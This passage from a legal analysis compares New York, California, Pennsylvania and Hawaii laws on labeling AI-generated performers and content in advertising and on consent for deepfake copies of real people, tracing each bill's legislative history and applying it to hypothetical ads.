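CCIA described New York's law as the model for SB 1050. The two laws have similar definitions and exemptions, but most of their practical rules are different.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | June 9, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Technology | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" | Generative AI only |
| Test of realism | What the maker intended | The impression the figure creates |
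| Role in the ad | Any | Prominent |
| Audio-only ads | Exempt | Covered |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge required | No condition |
| Who must label | A business that makes an ad for its own goods or services | A person who creates an ad and causes its publication |
| Wording | Not specified | Close to one of two phrases |
| Accessibility | Translation exempt | Translation and other accessibility features exempt |
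| Publishers | Exempt | Must stop an ad after receiving a court order |
| Civil penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Criminal penalty | None in the act | Misdemeanor |
| Who can enforce | Not named, probably the attorney general | Public prosecutors and people who lost money |

Neither law is stricter overall. A car ad in which an AI-generated waiter silently hands a real driver a coffee needs a label in New York, but probably not in California unless the waiter is illustrating or reacting to the sales message. A podcast ad with an AI-generated voice needs a label only in California.

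For a careful company, the largest difference may be that California's law, unlike New York's, applies even when the advertiser doesn't know that a performer is synthetic. In addition to labeling the synthetic performers it knows about, a California advertiser needs to find any others by asking agencies, stock libraries and influencers. Jablon and Malouf advised businesses to build a searchable inventory of their digital assets and to get contractual promises from vendors about synthetic content.

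### From February to August 2026

Senator Angelique Ashby introduced the bill on February 12. It covered any human-like figure made with AI, machine learning or "computational techniques", however small the figure's role. Its definition of an advertisement was wide enough to include radio. Broadcasters and streaming services could have been liable for ads that other people made.

The April 23 version fixed much of this. Ashby agreed to exclude audio-only ads, exempt translation and impose no duty on publishers until they received a court order. The Senate passed this version 38 to 0 on May 28.

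The bill changed again on June 11. The new version applied only to generative AI and no longer specified where the label had to go, as opponents had wanted, but it once again covered audio-only ads.

Tim Friedlander, a voice actor who co-founded the National Association of Voice Actors, argued for covering audio at a June 23 hearing. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2026), he said that a national network had replaced the voice talent on more than 100 radio stations with AI, and that people who listen to podcasts on their phones have no idea whether a voice is human.

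The California Broadcasters Association answered that local radio spots last 15 to 30 seconds and have no picture to put a caption on. This objection has merit, since the phrase "this performance features a synthetic performer" takes about three seconds to read aloud, a fifth of a 15-second spot. CCIA went further and claimed that the concern about synthetic performers was "at its weakest" in audio. Friedlander's point about podcasts is a good answer to that claim. The legislature kept audio ads in the bill.

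In June, the lobbyists disagreed about whether the bill covered only prominent performers. Robert Boykin of TechNet complained to the privacy committee about the recent removal of the word "prominently". A few minutes later, Patack asked the committee to clarify a new amendment that limited the duty to prominent performers. The committee's analysis of the June 11 text mentioned no such limit.

Zbur and another committee chair, Chris Ward, asked for a clearer definition of prominence, and Ashby promised more amendments. Amendments in August added the three-part definition and the accessibility exemption. LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026) lists two rounds that month, on August 13 and 19.

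On August 31, the Assembly passed the bill 66 to 7 and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 40 to 0. By then opponents had won most of their arguments about technology, placement and publishers. They had lost on audio, private lawsuits and their main demand, which was to require the label only on misleading ads.

### The narrower laws that opponents proposed

TechNet wanted a label only where the synthetic performer was "likely to deceive a reasonable consumer regarding a material claim or characteristic" of the product. A material claim is one that could affect the decision to buy. It argued that California advertising law had always tied disclosure to a risk of material deception, and that consumers would learn to ignore labels if harmless ads carried them.

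Under this proposal, the raincoat ad would need no label as long as the coat looked the same in real life. An ad in which a synthetic teenager's acne disappears would need one if the cream did not work that well. But in that case the ad would already be unlawful, because the False Advertising Law bans claims that an advertiser knew or should have known were misleading. TechNet's version would therefore have required labels mainly on ads that companies should not run, and it might have encouraged some companies to think that a label made a deceptive ad acceptable.

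In *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, suggested limiting the label to ads that look like genuine testimonials or professional endorsements. It pointed out that California does not make every ad disclose that the people in it are actors. Advertisers use phrases like "actor portrayal" when viewers might otherwise think they are seeing a real customer.

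This rule would cover an invented patient who praises a drug or an invented lawyer who recommends a firm. It would leave out the raincoat model and the voice that reads a slogan, because few viewers believe either is describing a personal experience. It would also be easier to apply than TechNet's test, since an advertiser can usually tell whether it has written a testimonial. It might also have ended some of the opposition, since Patack told the privacy committee that the Motion Picture Association would "in all likelihood" not oppose a bill limited to testimonials.

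Shane Gusman, who represented SAG-AFTRA at the hearings, answered that consumers deserve to know who is pitching a product to them. A viewer may assume that the person on screen is real and has benefited from the product, so in Gusman's view a synthetic performer is inherently misleading. Gusman's main example, the teenager in the acne ad, is persuasive, but it supports the Reason Foundation's rule at least as well as the union's, as Patack immediately said.

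Friedlander claimed that any unlabeled synthetic performer in a commercial is deceptive "by its very nature". This claim is hard to accept for the raincoat ad, because viewers already assume somebody paid the model to wear the coat.

The Senate Judiciary Committee gave better reasons for a broad rule. Synthetic performers can look more flawless than any real person could, which matters in ads for clothes and cosmetics even when nobody gives a testimonial. Some buyers may also want to know whether a company employs human actors before they buy from it. The second reason applies to every synthetic performer, however honest the ad. It also overlaps with the union's interest in protecting jobs, which Gusman acknowledged.

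A broad rule is also more practical, since producers can more easily find out whether a performer is AI-generated than predict what viewers will believe. The August definition of prominence reduced this advantage, because producers must now decide whether a background figure is "reacting" to a sales message.

The advertising industry did not accept the compromise. It argued that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

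### The failed bill on health ads

Another California bill, SB 1146, would have required a label on ads for health products that showed an AI-generated health care provider. Senator Lena Gonzalez wrote the bill, and the California Medical Association sponsored it. *SB 1146 (Gonzalez)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the spread of AI content in which medical professionals, "both fake and real", sell dubious products online.

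The bill covered both AI copies of real clinicians and invented clinicians. The version that the Medical Board of California (2026) summarized in May required the label to disclose that AI had generated or substantially altered the person in the ad and that "no human health care provider is depicted". The Senate passed the bill 36 to 0, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on August 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB1146*, 2026), and it went no further.

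The June version of SB 1050 would have left synthetic health care providers to SB 1146 if both bills became law. Since only SB 1050 did, its general rule applies to them. An invented cardiologist who recommends a supplement in a video will need a label from January. An AI copy of a real cardiologist will not, although using the copy without permission can still lead to a lawsuit. (Newsom also signed SB 1111, which expressly adds digital replicas to California's right of publicity.)

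The general label is also less informative than the one in SB 1146. Viewers who read that a white-coated figure is a "synthetic performer" learn that there was no actor. Many will have assumed the doctor was an actor anyway, and they need to know whether any clinician endorses the advice.

### Hidden marks in AI-generated content

The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to companies that make AI tools, and advertisers have no duties under it unless they also run such a tool. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers of generative AI systems to embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The mark, which software can detect, identifies the provider and the system and records when the content was made or altered. Providers must also offer a free detection tool.

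The original act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which Newsom also signed in 2026, removed that threshold immediately, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). It also shifted the act's emphasis from visible notices to embedded ones. Starting January 1, 2027, the day SB 1050 takes effect, large online platforms will have to detect embedded data about where content came from or give users a way to see it.

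An embedded mark does not replace the label in an ad, because consumers watching a commercial on television will never see the mark. In advertising, it is mainly useful as evidence. The furniture chain from the earlier example could check its stock footage for a mark before using it, and a prosecutor could check the finished video. California's labeling law applies whether or not the advertiser knows a performer is AI-generated, so the chain would be unwise not to check.

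A positive result would show that AI had generated or altered the footage, but not whether the ad needs a label. The AI might have changed only the wallpaper, so somebody would still have to decide whether the couple on the sofa were synthetic performers and whether they were prominent. A negative result would prove even less. The mark may have been removed, since the act requires providers to make marks hard to remove only as far as is technically feasible, or the footage may have come from a system whose maker ignored the law.

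## Pennsylvania: a label when AI content gives a false impression of a product

Governor Josh Shapiro signed Pennsylvania's Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act, SB 806, on October 22, 2026, and it takes effect on December 21. The act requires advertisers to add a label when AI content in an ad creates a "false consumer perception" of the product's "nature, origin or authenticity".

Lawyers disagree on whether Pennsylvania's law requires a label when an AI-generated image shows a product accurately but customers mistake it for a photograph. For example, a Philadelphia restaurant might generate a picture of its roast pork sandwich that looks exactly like the one it serves. The governor and the bill's sponsor have described the law in ways that its text does not support.

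### Synthetic content and the exemptions

A picture counts as synthetic content only if AI generated it or "significantly modified" it. The word "significantly" must exclude routine corrections, and the sponsor, Senator Nick Pisciottano, told WHYY that the law does not cover "every minor digital edit". If the restaurant photographs a real sandwich and uses AI to warm the color of the bread, the picture is probably not synthetic content. Using AI to add a second layer of pork probably would make it synthetic content, even though most of the picture is unchanged, because the customer is paying for the pork.

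Stanciuc lists three exemptions. The first covers anything evidently fictional, such as a singing sandwich. A cartoon chef holding up a lifelike generated sandwich is harder to classify, because only the chef is plainly fictional. The second exemption covers parody, satire, commentary and criticism.

The third exemption is for content that consists only of text, which is odd because the law's definition of synthetic content includes text. A restaurant could print AI-written reviews from invented diners without this label, though fake reviews can break other laws. The exemption would not apply if an AI-generated voice read the same reviews on the radio.

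Unlike New York's and California's laws, the act does not exclude copies of real people. If an AI copy of a famous chef claims to have invented the sandwich, the ad gives a false impression of the product's origin and seems to need a label. That requirement would be separate from Pennsylvania's law on digital forgery, which Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* discusses.

The phrase "nature, origin or authenticity" does not mention quantity, price or performance. If a restaurant's generated picture of a sandwich showed twice as much pork as it serves, the restaurant could argue that it had misled customers only about quantity. A court would probably answer that the amount of meat is part of a sandwich's nature. Loeb & Loeb quoted a co-sponsor who described the bill as aimed at AI content that makes a product "appear better than it is". That description is much broader than the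 three nouns in the act. For the act to reach that far, most ordinary exaggerations would have to count as false impressions of a product's "nature".

### The label's wording and placement

The advertisement must state that it "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence". California accepts wording close to its model phrases, but a Pennsylvania restaurant that shortened the message to "AI image" might not comply.

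Pennsylvania's law covers radio, unlike New York's. The act requires audio disclosures to be loud and slow enough to understand, and the full disclosure sentence takes about five seconds to read aloud, a third of a 15-second spot. On a screen, the label must stay up long enough to read. In print, which includes brochures and point-of-sale displays, the type must stand out from the background.

The label must appear the first time the ad presents the AI content, and in the same medium. If an AI-generated sandwich image appears four seconds into a video, a notice on the closing screen comes too late. A poster beside the cash register must carry the label itself; a notice on the restaurant's website does not count.

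The label must also be permanent or extremely hard to remove, where technically feasible. A caption under an Instagram post disappears when somebody saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, so the restaurant would be safer putting the words inside the image. Anyone could still crop out a corner or use common editing tools to paint over a line of text in seconds. Almost no label on a still picture would meet the rule if it were read literally, so courts will presumably accept one that is inside the image and not right at its edge.

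### Two readings of "false"

Loeb & Loeb saw two possible readings of the trigger. On the broad reading, an ad needs a label whenever it uses AI to depict the product. On the narrow reading, it needs one only if it also misrepresents the product in some way beyond the use of AI.

The restaurant's picture shows how far apart they are:

| Picture in the ad | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
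| Generated sandwich that matches the real one | Label | No label |
| Generated sandwich with twice as much pork | Label | Label |
| Real photo to which AI has added pork | Label | Label |
| Real photo with slightly warmer color | No label | No label |
| Accurate photo of the sandwich beside a generated diner | Probably no label | Probably no label |
| Flattering photo made without AI | No label | No label |

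The best argument for the narrow reading is grammatical. The false perception has to concern the goods or services, not the picture used to advertise them. If an AI-generated picture of a sandwich matches the sandwich sold, a customer who mistakes it for a photograph still gets the food she expected.

The required label is the best argument for the broad reading. Customers learn from it only that AI made or changed something in the ad. That corrects the belief that a camera took the picture, but customers still don't learn that the real sandwich contains half as much pork. Because the label does almost nothing to correct a false impression of the product, it suggests that legislators were not concerned only with misrepresented products.

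The broad reading also fits the text, though less well. A customer who sees a lifelike picture on a menu normally assumes that the kitchen made the food shown. If nobody ever made it, she has arguably formed a false belief about the "authenticity" of the goods. This argument is stronger for a one-of-a-kind item, such as a used sofa, because the buyer expects to receive the exact sofa pictured, while a diner doesn't expect to eat the exact sandwich in the picture.

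During the debate, a senator objected that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what". This is a real difficulty with food, because a photographer may choose the best of a dozen rolls, prop up the meat with toothpicks and brush it with oil. An AI-generated image of the sandwich may be no more flattering than that photograph. If the comparison is with the sandwich customers are served, both pictures are false, but only the generated one can need a label. According to Loeb & Loeb, neither chamber changed the language in response.

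Many of the complaints in Philadelphia are about the use of AI pictures itself. Djour Philly, a food influencer, told WHYY that real and fake pictures had become indistinguishable, and he doesn't accept restaurant advertising with AI-generated images. The broad reading would help people who share his concern, since they would at least learn which pictures were generated. The narrow reading would help them only when the food was worse than the picture. Another critic, on Reddit, wanted to shame restaurants that use AI instead of hiring a local photographer, but neither reading would require restaurants to hire one.

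The broad reading seems better for lifelike pictures of a product, because the label has so little use otherwise. But the grammatical argument is strong enough to give a restaurant with an accurate picture a respectable defense. Adding the label costs less than arguing that defense in court.

### Why a label may not save the ad

On the narrow reading, only ads that misrepresent what they sell need a label. Pennsylvania's false advertising law already prohibits most of these, as does Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Both laws apply whether or not the advertiser used AI.

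Suppose the restaurant posts the picture with twice as much pork and puts the required sentence in clear type across the bottom. It has met its duty under SB 806. A customer reads the sentence, orders the sandwich and gets half the meat she expected. She knew that AI made the picture but not how it differed from the food, and many accurate pictures would carry the same words. The restaurant could still face a false-advertising case because the act preserves all other legal remedies.

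The label might reduce the deception a little, since some customers will trust a generated picture less. A more specific notice, such as "Actual sandwich contains about half this much pork," would correct the false impression, but few restaurants would want to print it, and they would still have to include the sentence that the act requires. The simplest remedy is to generate a picture with the right amount of pork.

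The narrow reading also gives advertisers a reason to leave the label off. If only misleading ads need it, an advertiser who adds it seems to admit that the ad is misleading. A lawyer for an unhappy customer would likely raise this point. The restaurant could reply that it added the label out of caution because the law was unclear, and a judge would probably believe it.

On the broad reading, the label corrects the one false belief that an accurate AI-generated picture creates, so the ad should be lawful, but the label still does not excuse showing the extra pork.

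### What Shapiro and Pisciottano told the public

When Shapiro signed the bill, he wrote on Facebook that "any advertisement in the Commonwealth that uses AI technology" would have to make that clear. The law is narrower than that on either reading. If an ad shows an accurate photograph of a sandwich and plays AI-generated background music, it uses AI but gives no false impression of the food. An AI-written slogan falls under the text exemption.

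Pisciottano has described the law in different ways. In a television station's report on the bill's passage, he said that an AI-generated ad on Facebook would have to carry a disclaimer at the bottom. On the Senate floor, he said that Pennsylvanians deserve to know whether an ad "was created by a person or generated by AI". Loeb & Loeb quoted a narrower example from a press release, an AI-generated image that could make consumers think "they are seeing an actual product". That example matches the broad reading almost exactly and is the most useful of his statements for defending it. In November, however, he told WHYY that the law was specific to content that creates a false consumer perception, which only repeats the disputed phrase.

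Judges generally consider legislators' remarks only when a statute is unclear, and even then give limited weight to what one member said. The trigger is unclear enough for Pisciottano's floor speech to be relevant, but his colleagues voted for the text, and at least one co-sponsor described it more narrowly. A governor's Facebook post carries even less weight. Its main effect may be that small businesses hear the governor's version and label everything.

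Libby O'Neill, who wrote the Loeb & Loeb analysis, told WHYY that "what [the law] says and what its goal might be could be different things." One reason is that the broad descriptions fit earlier versions of the bill quite well.

### How the narrow trigger arose

The first attempt, House Bill 1598, would have applied whether or not the content gave a false impression of a product. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2023 HB1598 Amended* (2023) would have made it an unfair trade practice to knowingly or recklessly create, distribute or publish "any content generated by artificial intelligence" without a clear disclosure. The bill expressly covered written text and was not limited to advertising, so an AI-written instruction manual might have needed a label.

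The House passed the bill in April 2024 by 146 votes to 54. Fortune (2024) reported that the Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry opposed the notification rule because it was not limited to deceptive material and could expose businesses to civil lawsuits. The bill died in the Senate.

Its sponsor, Representative Chris Pielli, tried again in January 2025 with House Bill 95. In June 2025 Pisciottano introduced SB 806 in the Senate. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, this bill too would make unlabeled AI content an unfair trade practice, whether or not it misled anyone.

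The important change came in the Senate's communications and technology committee on May 6, 2026. That day Aaron Riggleman, a lobbyist for the Chamber, sent the committee's members a letter supporting amendment A03233. Riggleman (2026) explained in *PA Chamber memo* that the amendment turned the bill into a separate act on deceptive uses of synthetic content, narrowed its scope and added exemptions. It also left enforcement to the attorney general and district attorneys.

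These changes answered both of the Chamber's objections from 2024. Requiring a label only when content creates a false perception limited the duty to deceptive material. Moving the rule out of the state's general consumer protection law, which lets consumers who lose money sue, removed the threat of private lawsuits over a missing label. Riggleman called the result "significantly more workable" but said the bill might need further changes for clarity.

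The committee amended the bill and approved it unanimously. Senator Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican co-sponsor, accurately said in KYW Newsradio's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to mark AI-generated videos, images in advertisements* that the new version applied to ads that create "a false consumer perception". But Pennsylvania Senate Democrats' *AI Transparency* (2026), Pisciottano's press release of the same day, still described the bill as he had introduced it eleven months earlier, with a duty to disclose AI-generated images, audio, video and text used to sell consumer goods.

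The Senate amended SB 806 again on June 10 and passed it 48 to 2. A week later the House passed its own bill, HB 95, 124 to 78. In a statement from the Pennsylvania House Democrats, Pielli summed up the bill as "If it's AI, it has to say it's AI". The Altoona Mirror's *Pa. House passes bill requiring disclosure of AI imagery in ads* (2026) likewise described a general duty to disclose AI-generated imagery in advertising, whether or not the imagery misleads anyone.

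HB 95 went to the Senate committee on June 22 and got no further. In October the House took up the Senate's bill, SB 806, instead. Members rejected two amendments, each by 100 votes to 103, and then passed the bill by 163 to 40 on October 7. That was 39 more votes than HB 95 had received in the House less than four months earlier. The Chamber's support probably helped, though the roll calls cannot show how much.

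Pielli and Pisciottano got a law, and the Chamber got most of the limits it had asked for. The compromise also produced the ambiguity. A duty to label all AI content would not need a definition of "false", but SB 806 requires a label only when the content gives a false impression of a product. That trigger comes from bans on deceptive ads, which don't need an AI label.

### Knowledge, penalties and enforcement

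SB 806 applies to an advertiser who runs an unlabeled ad knowingly, recklessly or willfully, according to Stanciuc. This is stricter than New York's actual-knowledge rule and more lenient than California's label requirement, which has no knowledge condition. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known, serious risk. A restaurant that buys 40 pictures of its dishes from a freelancer who has never visited the kitchen would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect AI. A restaurant that hired an established food photographer who secretly used AI would have a good defense.

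It is less clear what the advertiser has to know. The owner may know that AI made the picture but believe that it is a fair likeness of the sandwich. If prosecutors must prove recklessness about the false impression as well as about the use of AI, such a case is difficult under the narrow reading. It is easy under the broad reading, because anyone who posts a lifelike generated picture without comment can guess that people will take it for a photograph.

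The attorney general or a district attorney can ask a court to stop the ad, or can sue for a civil fine of up to $3,000, plus attorney fees and court costs. According to PRIA, a site that summarizes legislation, the fine applies to each violation, and a court can also award damages. The restaurant's maximum fine would be $120,000 if each of its 40 pictures were a separate violation, or $3,000 if the whole menu were one violation.

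Customers cannot sue over the missing label, although they may still have a claim under other laws if the picture misled them and they lost money. The attorney general and the district attorneys of Pennsylvania's 67 counties therefore decide which ads to pursue. Until an appeals court settles the meaning of "false", prosecutors in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh could disagree about whether an accurate AI-generated picture of a sandwich is a violation.

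HB 95 would have exempted media companies that unknowingly ran an unlabeled ad. SB 806's three exemptions all cover types of content, so a newspaper or website's only protection is that the duty falls on advertisers. That should also protect a delivery app that only displays a picture supplied by the restaurant. If the app generates the picture because the restaurant didn't supply one, either business might be the advertiser.

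## Hawaii: consent before an ad copies a real person

Hawaii's law requires written consent instead of a label. Governor Josh Green signed House Bill 2137 as Act 247 on July 14, 2026, and it took effect the same day, with no grace period for ads already running.

The act is a general law on deepfakes, meaning realistic AI fakes of real people. It covers three situations: using a deepfake in advertising, publishing one that causes harm, and using one to commit fraud, defamation, harassment or another crime. Any one of these is enough, so a person imitated in an ad does not have to prove harm. If a Honolulu hotel generates a video of a retired champion surfer praising its breakfast, it needs her written permission, even if the video is flattering and the praise matches her real opinion.

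### What counts as a digital imitation

The signed text from the Hawaii State Legislature covers a digital imitation only if it portrays the person "in a sound recording or audiovisual work" in which she did not perform or appear. A bus shelter ad with a single AI-generated photograph of the surfer is neither a sound recording nor, in ordinary usage, an audiovisual work, so the act may not cover it.

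An earlier draft had no such limit and covered any "depiction, audio, or video" that realistically appeared to portray someone. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, proposed the narrower wording in April. Its testimony is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Two Senate committees adopted the wording almost exactly and called the change a clarification in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3740* (2026).

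The surfer could answer that the definition begins with the word "depiction", and that the act's exception for publishers mentions newspapers, magazines and transit ads, which mostly carry still pictures. A similar argument works fairly well for New York's labeling law, but it is weaker here because Hawaii's definition names the kinds of work it covers.

It is also unclear whether Hawaii's law covers altered footage. If the surfer filmed a real sunscreen commercial and the hotel used AI to make her praise pancakes in it, the hotel could argue that she did appear in the video. California addressed this problem in a 2024 law on performers' contracts, which defines a replica to include a real performance whose "fundamental character" has materially changed, as Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing “Digital Replicas” of Performers* (2024) explains. Hawaii's definition has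 no equivalent wording, but a judge could reasonably find that the surfer never performed in an ad about pancakes.

The act also covers only AI-generated imitations. The earlier draft had covered "computer-synthesized" ones too, which could have included a digital double that animators built by hand, but no version covered human impersonators.

A chance resemblance probably does not trigger the consent requirement, because the imitation must be "derived from or based upon" the identifying characteristics of a particular person. If the hotel asks an image generator for a friendly receptionist and the result happens to look like a woman who works in Hilo, the hotel did not set out to copy anyone. That would be harder to argue if the hotel kept running the video after she complained.

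### Would a label make the copy unrealistic?

The act covers only imitations "so lifelike" that they seem authentic, so a hotel that copies a person without permission might put "AI-generated" across the screen and argue that the copy would no longer fool a reasonable viewer.

This argument is clever but probably wrong. The words "so lifelike" describe the face and voice, not the caption. The second-to-last draft also required a label on any "realistic digital imitation" published without consent, which would have made little sense if a label made the imitation unrealistic. But legislators deleted that requirement, so the final text does not contain the best evidence against the hotel.

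### What the advertiser has to know

An advertiser breaks the law only if it publishes the imitation "knowingly". The hotel clearly has to know that it is publishing an AI copy of the surfer. Whether the hotel also has to know that she never agreed is less clear, and this matters when an agency wrongly assures the hotel that it has her signature.

The bill's history suggests the hotel's mistake is no defense. In March a Senate committee limited the ban to people who published an imitation "with the knowledge that the individual did not consent". The Hawaii State Commission on the Status of Women warned this could become a loophole and asked for the old wording back. Two other committees restored it in April. An advertiser should therefore ask to see the signed permission instead of accepting an agency's word for it.

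Hawaii's law covers advertising agencies more clearly than New York's or California's does. It also applies to anyone who causes publication, so it can reach both the hotel that orders a campaign and the agency that places it. An agency that only makes the video and hands it over is probably not liable. The original bill would also have banned creating an imitation, but the attorney general's office advised against punishing people for material they never show to the public.

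### Parody, biography and other exemptions

The act exempts parody, satire, commentary, criticism, scholarship and political or educational expression. It also exempts AI illustrations in news reports, and portrayals of people as themselves in a documentary, history or biography, even a partly fictional one. An ad for exempt content is also exempt, as long as the copy of the person is relevant to the subject of the work.

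A studio could therefore put an AI copy of the surfer in the trailer for a film about her career. If it cast the copy as a fictional character in a thriller, the studio would probably need her permission to use it in the trailer, because the copy would not be portraying her.

The parody exemption may be the easiest for advertisers to exploit. It doesn't require the parody to be noncommercial, and the Senate dropped an earlier requirement that it not be intended to deceive a reasonable person. The hotel could show the surfer fighting a seagull for a pancake and call the ad a parody. A court might object that the ad uses her famous face for humor without joking about her. The term "educational expression" is similarly vague. A supplement company might say that a copied doctor is teaching viewers about vitamins, though a judge would have good reason to treat the ad as a sales pitch.

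The film studios also asked legislators to keep an exemption for any other use that the First Amendment protects. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General objected that the Constitution also protects ads to some extent, so the exemption could have kept the label requirement then in the bill from applying in most cases. Legislators removed the exemption. Advertisers can still raise the First Amendment in court, since a state statute cannot take that defense away.

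SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported the New York and California labels. Its Hawaii local also supported Hawaii's bill in February, but in March the union joined the studios and the record companies in opposing the bill unless legislators amended it, according to testimony published by the Hawaii State Legislature (2026).

### Stations and websites that carry the ad

The act's exception for publishers covers them only when they distribute other people's content, so a station that generates the copy of the surfer for the hotel is still responsible for it. New York's exemption does not clearly distinguish between distributing content and making it.

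A House committee deleted an early version of this exception in February. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026) had warned that a law that treats some speakers better than others could face the strictest kind of constitutional review. A federal court had just blocked Hawaii's law on election deepfakes. A Senate committee nevertheless added a new exception in March.

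Publishers in Hawaii also have no duty to act after a court rules, a duty that publishers in California will have from January. If the surfer wins an order against the hotel, she has to rely on the hotel to withdraw the ad from every station running it.

### Damages and public enforcement

The person copied can ask a court to stop the ad and can claim either her actual losses or up to $25,000 per advertisement. The per-advertisement amount matters most to someone who cannot prove a financial loss. Actual losses have no cap, so a famous surfer who charges $200,000 for an endorsement would claim those instead.

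The House had approved damages of up to $50,000 per violation in addition to actual losses. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3355* (2026), a Senate committee halved that cap and made claimants choose between those damages and their actual losses.

"Per advertisement" is clearer than anything in the other three laws about what counts as a violation. A video that runs 500 times on local television is still one ad. But if the hotel cut the same footage into 30-, 15- and six-second versions, the surfer could argue that these are three ads, which would raise the cap to $75,000. The phrase fits the rest of the act badly because the act also covers deepfakes that are not ads, such as one made to harass an ex-wife. The Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* (2026) described the cap as $25,000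 "per piece of content", which would make more sense but is not the statute's wording.

A court can add punitive damages if the claimant proves malice, and can order the advertiser to pay reasonable attorneys' fees. Without the prospect of a fee award, someone who isn't famous might not find a lawyer for a small claim. In cases of broad public interest or widespread harm, the attorney general can seek an injunction or similar order, but not a fine.

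The ten-year limit on claims by estates leaves out long-dead celebrities. Duke Kahanamoku, the Olympic swimmer who popularized surfing, died in 1968, so his estate has no claim under Act 247 if a hotel puts an AI copy of him in a commercial today. It may have a claim under Hawaii's older publicity law, which protects people for 70 years after death.

### The labels that legislators removed

Until late April 2026, the bill had two labeling rules, the first for copies of real people. Early on, that rule required a label even when the person had agreed to the copy, which the attorney general's office called potentially overbroad. Legislators then limited it to copies published without consent. The draft suggested the wording "This is an AI-generated depiction and not an authentic recording of", followed by the person's name.

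The label rule made no sense for ads, because publishing the copy without consent was already unlawful, with or without a label. The rule could have mattered for a harmless deepfake that wasn't advertising anything, but its removal didn't relieve advertisers of any real duty.

The second rule was much more important. As introduced in January, it closely followed New York's law on synthetic performers, down to the size of the fines. In March the Senate's labor and technology committee narrowed it to performers used in a "materially deceptive manner". The Hawaii State Legislature's last draft with labels gave that phrase two meanings:

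- presenting the synthetic performer as a real person, with a name or biographical details, who recounts her own experience of the product
- stating that the performer holds a particular license, degree or institutional affiliation, such as that of a physician or lawyer

Under this draft, the hotel would have needed a label for an invented "Leilani from Kailua" who describes how its spa cured her back pain, but not for a generated woman lying silently by the pool. The draft is close to the rule the Reason Foundation later suggested for California, and no other state among the four came as near to adopting that rule.

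The conference committee then removed both rules. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26* (2026) lists the deletions without giving a reason. Technology trade groups had called the bill too broad and vague, and the attorney general's office had repeatedly raised free-speech problems. Either objection could explain the decision. The narrowing could also explain it, because an invented patient or a fake doctor's license can already break the law against deceptive advertising, and a label would add little.

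In the final votes on May 6, the Senate passed the bill 25 to 0 and the House passed it with four members voting no, according to the bill history in *HB 2137* (2026), a page from the Honolulu news organization Civil Beat.

### A law firm's different account

In a July post, *Hawaii Enacts a “Synthetic Performer” Law*, the law firm Kelley Drye said Hawaii had enacted a law "virtually identical" to New York's. The firm described the same labeling duty and exemptions, and advised advertisers that complying with New York's law likely meant complying with Hawaii's.

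The signed act contains none of this. The post resembles the second part of the Hawaii House draft from March, so the firm may have read an old version of the bill. The post doesn't match even the last draft that required labels, because that draft applied only to materially deceptive uses.

The firm does not appear to have corrected the post, and no separate Hawaii act appears to make it accurate. The governor's announcement describes Act 247 as a law on deepfakes and does not mention labels for synthetic performers. Green signed another AI law with disclosure duties, Act 248, on the same day, but it concerns companion chatbots.

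If an advertiser believed the post, it might unnecessarily label an AI-generated model in Hawaii, which would do little harm. A more serious mistake would be to check only New York's labeling law, find nothing in it about copies of real people, and then run an ad with such a copy in Hawaii without written permission.

### Consent in New York, California and Pennsylvania

The hotel would need the surfer's permission in the other three states too, mostly under laws much older than generative AI.

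New York's Civil Rights Law has long required written consent before an advertiser uses a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice. It protects private people as well as celebrities. S.8391/A.8882, the law on deceased people that Governor Hochul signed with the labeling act, expands section 50-f of the same statute (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). Heirs can enforce that section for 40 years after a death.

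California's general consent rule is section 3344 of the Civil Code. SB 1111 expressly mentions digital replicas, which should end most arguments about whether an AI copy is a "likeness". A separate section protects celebrities for 70 years after they die.

Pennsylvania's publicity statute requires written consent, but it covers only people whose name or likeness has commercial value that was developed by investing time, effort and money. The surfer qualifies easily, but a hotel clerk probably does not. The state's Act 35 of 2025 protects everyone, but it is a criminal law on digital forgery. Prosecutors generally must show that the maker meant to defraud or injure someone, or knew that the forgery would help someone else do so. A hotel that copied the surfer just to avoid her fee might deny that intent, although presenting an invented endorsement as genuine looks much like fraud.

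| Law | Form of consent | Damages without proof of loss | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, Act 247 | Express and written | Up to $25,000 per ad | 10 years |
| Hawaii, older publicity law | Express or implied | $10,000 per violation | 70 years |
| California | Prior consent, not necessarily written | $750 | 70 years |
| New York | Written for a living person | No fixed sum for a living person | 40 years |
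| Pennsylvania | Written | No fixed sum | 30 years |

People who are not famous gain the most from Hawaii's act. Suppose a hotel clones a desk clerk's voice without asking her, for a radio ad that a voice actor would have charged $300 to record. In Pennsylvania she might have no claim under the publicity statute. In New York she would have to prove her damages, though a jury could add more if the hotel acted knowingly. In California she could claim the greater of $750 or her actual losses, plus any profits from using her voice. In Hawaii a court could award her up to $25,000, plus her lawyer's fees.

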